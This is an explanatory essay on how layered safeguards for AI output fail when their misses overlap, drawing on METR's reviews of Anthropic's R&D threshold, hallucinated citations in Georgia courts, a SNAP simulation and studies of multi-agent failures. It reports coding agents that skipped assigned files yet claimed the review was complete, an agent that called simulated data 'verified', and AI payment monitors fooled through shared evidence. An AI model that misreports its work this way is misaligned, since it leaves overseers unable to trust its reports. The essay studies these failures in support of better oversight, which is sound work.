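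Someone still has to judge which measurements count towards a numerical threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but had not doubled its pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

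In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, explaining that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either kind of evidence, so the threshold can be met on a forecast before anyone can measure it.

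More measurement might not have settled the matter. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic had to show that the upper bound was below two, the kind of test a cautious hospital would apply to its hallucination rate, it could not have done so with these figures.

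Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be legitimate, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's word. The review was still useful. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

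In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expects that a leading laboratory whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a way around it. He would prefer laboratories to keep to their thresholds even then. A badly chosen threshold can hold back a harmless system, but an organisation that decides whether a threshold counts after seeing the result loses most of the benefit of setting it in advance. A hospital can avoid some of this problem by writing down beforehand who will make the decision, what evidence they will use, and what happens if the estimate's range includes the threshold.

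## How much risk remains when the safeguards are combined?

Several weak safeguards provide strong protection together only if they miss different errors. The more their misses overlap, the less risk each added safeguard removes, and the reduction can be much smaller than expected from its catch rate.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The argument for layered safeguards relies on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 wrong drafts and two checks each miss 30% of them. If the checks fail independently, the first misses 300 and the second misses 30% of those, so 90 (9%) get past both.

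Now suppose there are 200 errors that neither check can detect. Each check still misses 300 in total, so it misses 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. If the checks miss those independently, both miss 12.5% of 12.5% of the 800, or 12.5 errors. In total, about 212 errors (21.25%) escape both checks, more than twice as many as before, although each check's miss rate is the same.

The general formula is:

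share of errors that both checks miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and the covariance is the share of errors that both checks miss minus the share they would both miss if their misses were independent. In the example with 200 undetectable errors, the covariance is 0.2125 − 0.09, or 0.1225. If both checks missed exactly the same 300 errors, it would be 0.21, and the second check would catch no additional errors. The covariance can also be negative, as it would be if each check caught everything the other missed and no errors escaped.

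Two checks can tend to miss the same errors even when every error can be caught. For example, if half of the errors are hard to spot, and each check misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, each check misses 30% overall. If the checks' misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 13% of errors, which is more than the 9% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Wang and colleagues express the share of errors that get past both checks as the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. A buyer should ask for the second of these rates, because a vendor's overall catch rate can be misleading. With 200 undetectable errors, for example, the second check would catch 70% of all errors if used alone, but it catches only 29% of those the first check missed.

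More checks of the same kind don't help much. A third check that also misses 30% would cut the share of errors that escape from 9% to 2.7% if all three were independent, but only from 21.25% to about 20.2% if none of them could detect those 200 errors. Each extra reviewer may also introduce errors into some correct drafts, which this formula leaves out.

### Why checks miss the same errors

Checks often rely on the same information. If a patient's record doesn't say which test a stool sample is for, the drafting tool, an AI reviewer and the clinician all lack the fact they need to give the right waiting time. Adding another reviewer who sees only the same record wouldn't help.

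Wang and colleagues cite two experiments that show how much the source of information matters. Zanolini tested AI monitors that approve payments, and every reliable way of fooling them worked through evidence that the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. The other experiment introduced faults into messages between AI agents. Teams that passed information along a chain or through a hierarchy kept only about 3% task success, while teams with a flat structure kept 53% because the evidence could still arrive by another route.

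Another shared weakness is that a plausibly worded error can get past every check that relies on reading. In a further experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that AI systems can turn weakly supported claims into polished text that no longer shows any doubt, so a later reviewer has no reason to examine those claims more closely than the rest. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

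When reviewers have a heavy workload, the failure of one safeguard can also weaken another. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer with little time checks the drafts that seem riskiest and lets the others through. When high-risk drafts become more common, the queue gets longer and the reviewer passes more intermediate-risk drafts unchecked. If clinicians behave this way, a tool that wrongly passes its release test also weakens the human review that should catch its errors.

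Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once postpones overload by about 2.6 years.

### Do reviewers relax when another check exists?

People may put in less effort when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this in two experiments in which participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists read mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

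Cymek found no sign of loafing when the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. People in pairs spent more time and searched more of each image than people working alone. They found more targets, but also raised more false alarms.

When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. There was no detectable difference in the number of targets they found, though groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a moderate one. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

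Some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews are less reassuring. In one, people who checked a document after somebody else spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, two people monitored an automated system at the same time, and each checked so much less that together they did not check significantly more than one person alone.

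A reviewer therefore seems most likely to relax after seeing good work from an earlier check. A clinician who sees "no problems found" beside every draft is in a similar position. A hospital could hide the AI reviewer's verdict until the clinician has decided, but the clinician would then have to decide without suspicious sentences being flagged.

The earlier check may not have happened. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed to have completed the review or did not disclose the skipped files.

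AI reviewers can also check less carefully, as Lijo's did when the instructions understated the error rate. Telling an AI reviewer about a good test score may have the same effect.

### Two signatures on one draft

Two checks can give little more protection than one. Naito cites a Georgia divorce case in which invented precedents got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court. Judge Watkins (2025) set out the details for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*.

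In a Georgia divorce case, a wife asked the trial court to set aside the divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice by publication. The court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order, so the judge seems to have signed a document written by the lawyer whose citations needed checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders.

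On appeal, the wife pointed out the invented cases in the order. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were either invented or irrelevant. The appeal court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, the maximum allowed. It did not determine who or what had put the invented cases into the order, and it could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

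One case can't show how often judges miss invented precedents that a lawyer has also missed. In this case, the error came to light because someone with a strong interest in finding it looked for it. A second official without that interest might also have signed the same draft.

Georgia courts have had similar problems since. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling about another order that a party's attorney had drafted. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports on a murder case in which a prosecutor used AI to draft the order denying the defendant a new trial. A court could make its own check more independent by having a clerk look up every citation before the judge signs.

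### Combining AI flags with ordinary review

Two checks should work better together when each can find errors the other cannot. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated such a combination for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of their cost. A state can reduce its errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before it pays.

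In the simulation's ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest ones for errors. In AI-flagged review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. It might detect that a caseworker copied a wage incorrectly from a payslip, but not that an applicant has a job they never mentioned. In combined review, staff check the AI's flags first and then search the unflagged cases.

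Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below that threshold, ordinary review 25 and AI-flagged review 19. Combined review's main advantage over ordinary review was its lower cost. In the jurisdictions where both got below 6%, ordinary review cost about seven times as much at the median.

Chohlas-Wood assumed the catch rates behind these results rather than measuring them: the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect, staff would then correct 80% of the real errors they checked, and an ordinary check would have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in one part of a case. The simulation also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, so it leaves out some of the shared failures that make combined safeguards weaker.

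The 50% rate applies even to errors that leave no trace in the file. That seems generous for a ten-minute check unless staff contact the applicant. Chohlas-Wood's sensitivity tests try only higher rates. If staff read only the file the AI has already read, neither will find the undisclosed job, and combined review will do worse than in the simulation.

The simulation still gives a reason to combine checks that have different strengths. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that met the target ranged from 14 to 27 with AI flags alone, but only from 25 to 27 with combined review. Combined review is therefore less risky for a state that doesn't know what its AI will miss.

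### Errors in long agent tasks

AI agents often fail to notice an error even when a long task gives them many chances to. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In the runs where they could time the error, it typically entered about 18% of the way through and became visible only much later.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

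The researchers also judged which controls could have observed and reached each error.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence agents ignored | 74% |
| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 43% |
| Rules for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
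| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

Human review was never the most direct remedy. But the 33% is weak evidence about what a person would catch, because the original runs involved no people and the researchers did not repeat any run with a control added. An AI also did the annotation, and nobody has yet compared its judgements with a human annotator's. The finding about ignored evidence is firmer because each annotation points to a step that a reader can look up.

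The amount of human review a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its own doubtful answers. Wang and colleagues cite *READY or Not*, which tested AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability requirement, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, but Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

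The rule chose cases by each agent's stated confidence, so Sonnet 5's confidence was presumably a better guide to its errors. These shares also depend on an assumed success rate for the reviewers. A 76% target is low for medical work, since a system that just meets it gets 24% of cases wrong.

### Estimating what still gets through

No one can count the errors that every safeguard missed, so an organisation has to estimate them after release. Override logs, which record the changes reviewers make, are the source that takes the least work to collect, but they are easy to misread. Suppose clinicians receive 10,000 drafts a month, 5% of the drafts are wrong, and the clinicians catch 60% of the errors. The log shows 300 corrections, and the clinicians miss 200 errors. If the number of drafts doubles and the catch rate falls to 30%, the log still shows 300 corrections, but the clinicians miss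 700 errors.

Planted errors can be used to estimate the catch rate, which the log doesn't show. If clinicians catch 60 of 100 planted errors and log 300 real ones, the tool probably made about 500 errors, of which they missed 200. The margin of error on the catch rate is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so they could have missed anywhere from about 130 to 300. The number could be higher still if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. For example, if clinicians caught only 40% of real errors, they missed 450. Naito recommends testing regularly with planted errors and keeping workloads below the level at which reviewers' error rates start to rise.

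A second review of a random sample can find errors without anyone having to guess beforehand what they will look like. SNAP already does this well. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. They can find errors that nobody could have found in the original file.

A hospital could have experts recheck 1,000 of the replies it has sent, using the full record and calling patients where necessary. If they found 12 harmful errors, the estimated rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%. If the hospital sends 200,000 replies a year, that means roughly 1,200 to 4,200 harmful errors a year.

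Incident reports can reveal rare, serious errors that a sample of 1,000 would probably miss, as well as kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. They can't give a reliable error rate, but the hospital can use each confirmed incident as a model for new planted errors, to test whether its reviewers would catch the same mistake next time.

The hospital should track the number of escaped errors as well as the rate. In Naito's example, better screening halves an agency's error rate, but AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

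### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same drafts separately can also provide an estimate of the errors that both missed. The method resembles one that ecologists use to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then catching a second batch. If reviewer A finds a errors, reviewer B finds b, and they have k in common, the estimated total is:

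a × b / k

Suppose reviewers A and B each find 280 errors, with 196 in common. B has then found 70% of the errors that A found. If the reviewers are independent, B should also have found about 70% of all the errors, so the total is about 280/0.7, or 400. Together the reviewers have found 364 different errors, which leaves about 36 undetected.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. The table compares two independent reviewers with two who both miss the same 20% of the errors but are independent on the rest. In both cases the true number of errors is 400, and each reviewer misses 30% of them.

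| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors A finds | 280 | 280 |
| Errors B finds | 280 | 280 |
| Errors in common | 196 | 245 |
| Different errors found | 364 | 315 |
| Estimated total | 400 | 320 |
| Estimated undetected errors | 36 | 5 |
| Actual undetected errors | 36 | 85 |

With the shared blind spot, the estimated number of undetected errors falls from 36 to 5, while the actual number rises from 36 to 85. The reviewers agree more often because they find the same errors, and the estimate leaves out the 80 that neither of them can detect. A manager might mistake this agreement for a sign that the review is thorough.

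A hospital should therefore treat the result as a minimum whenever the reviewers are likely to miss the same things. It can make such shared misses less likely by hiding A's marks from B and by giving B information that A did not have, such as details from a phone call with the patient.
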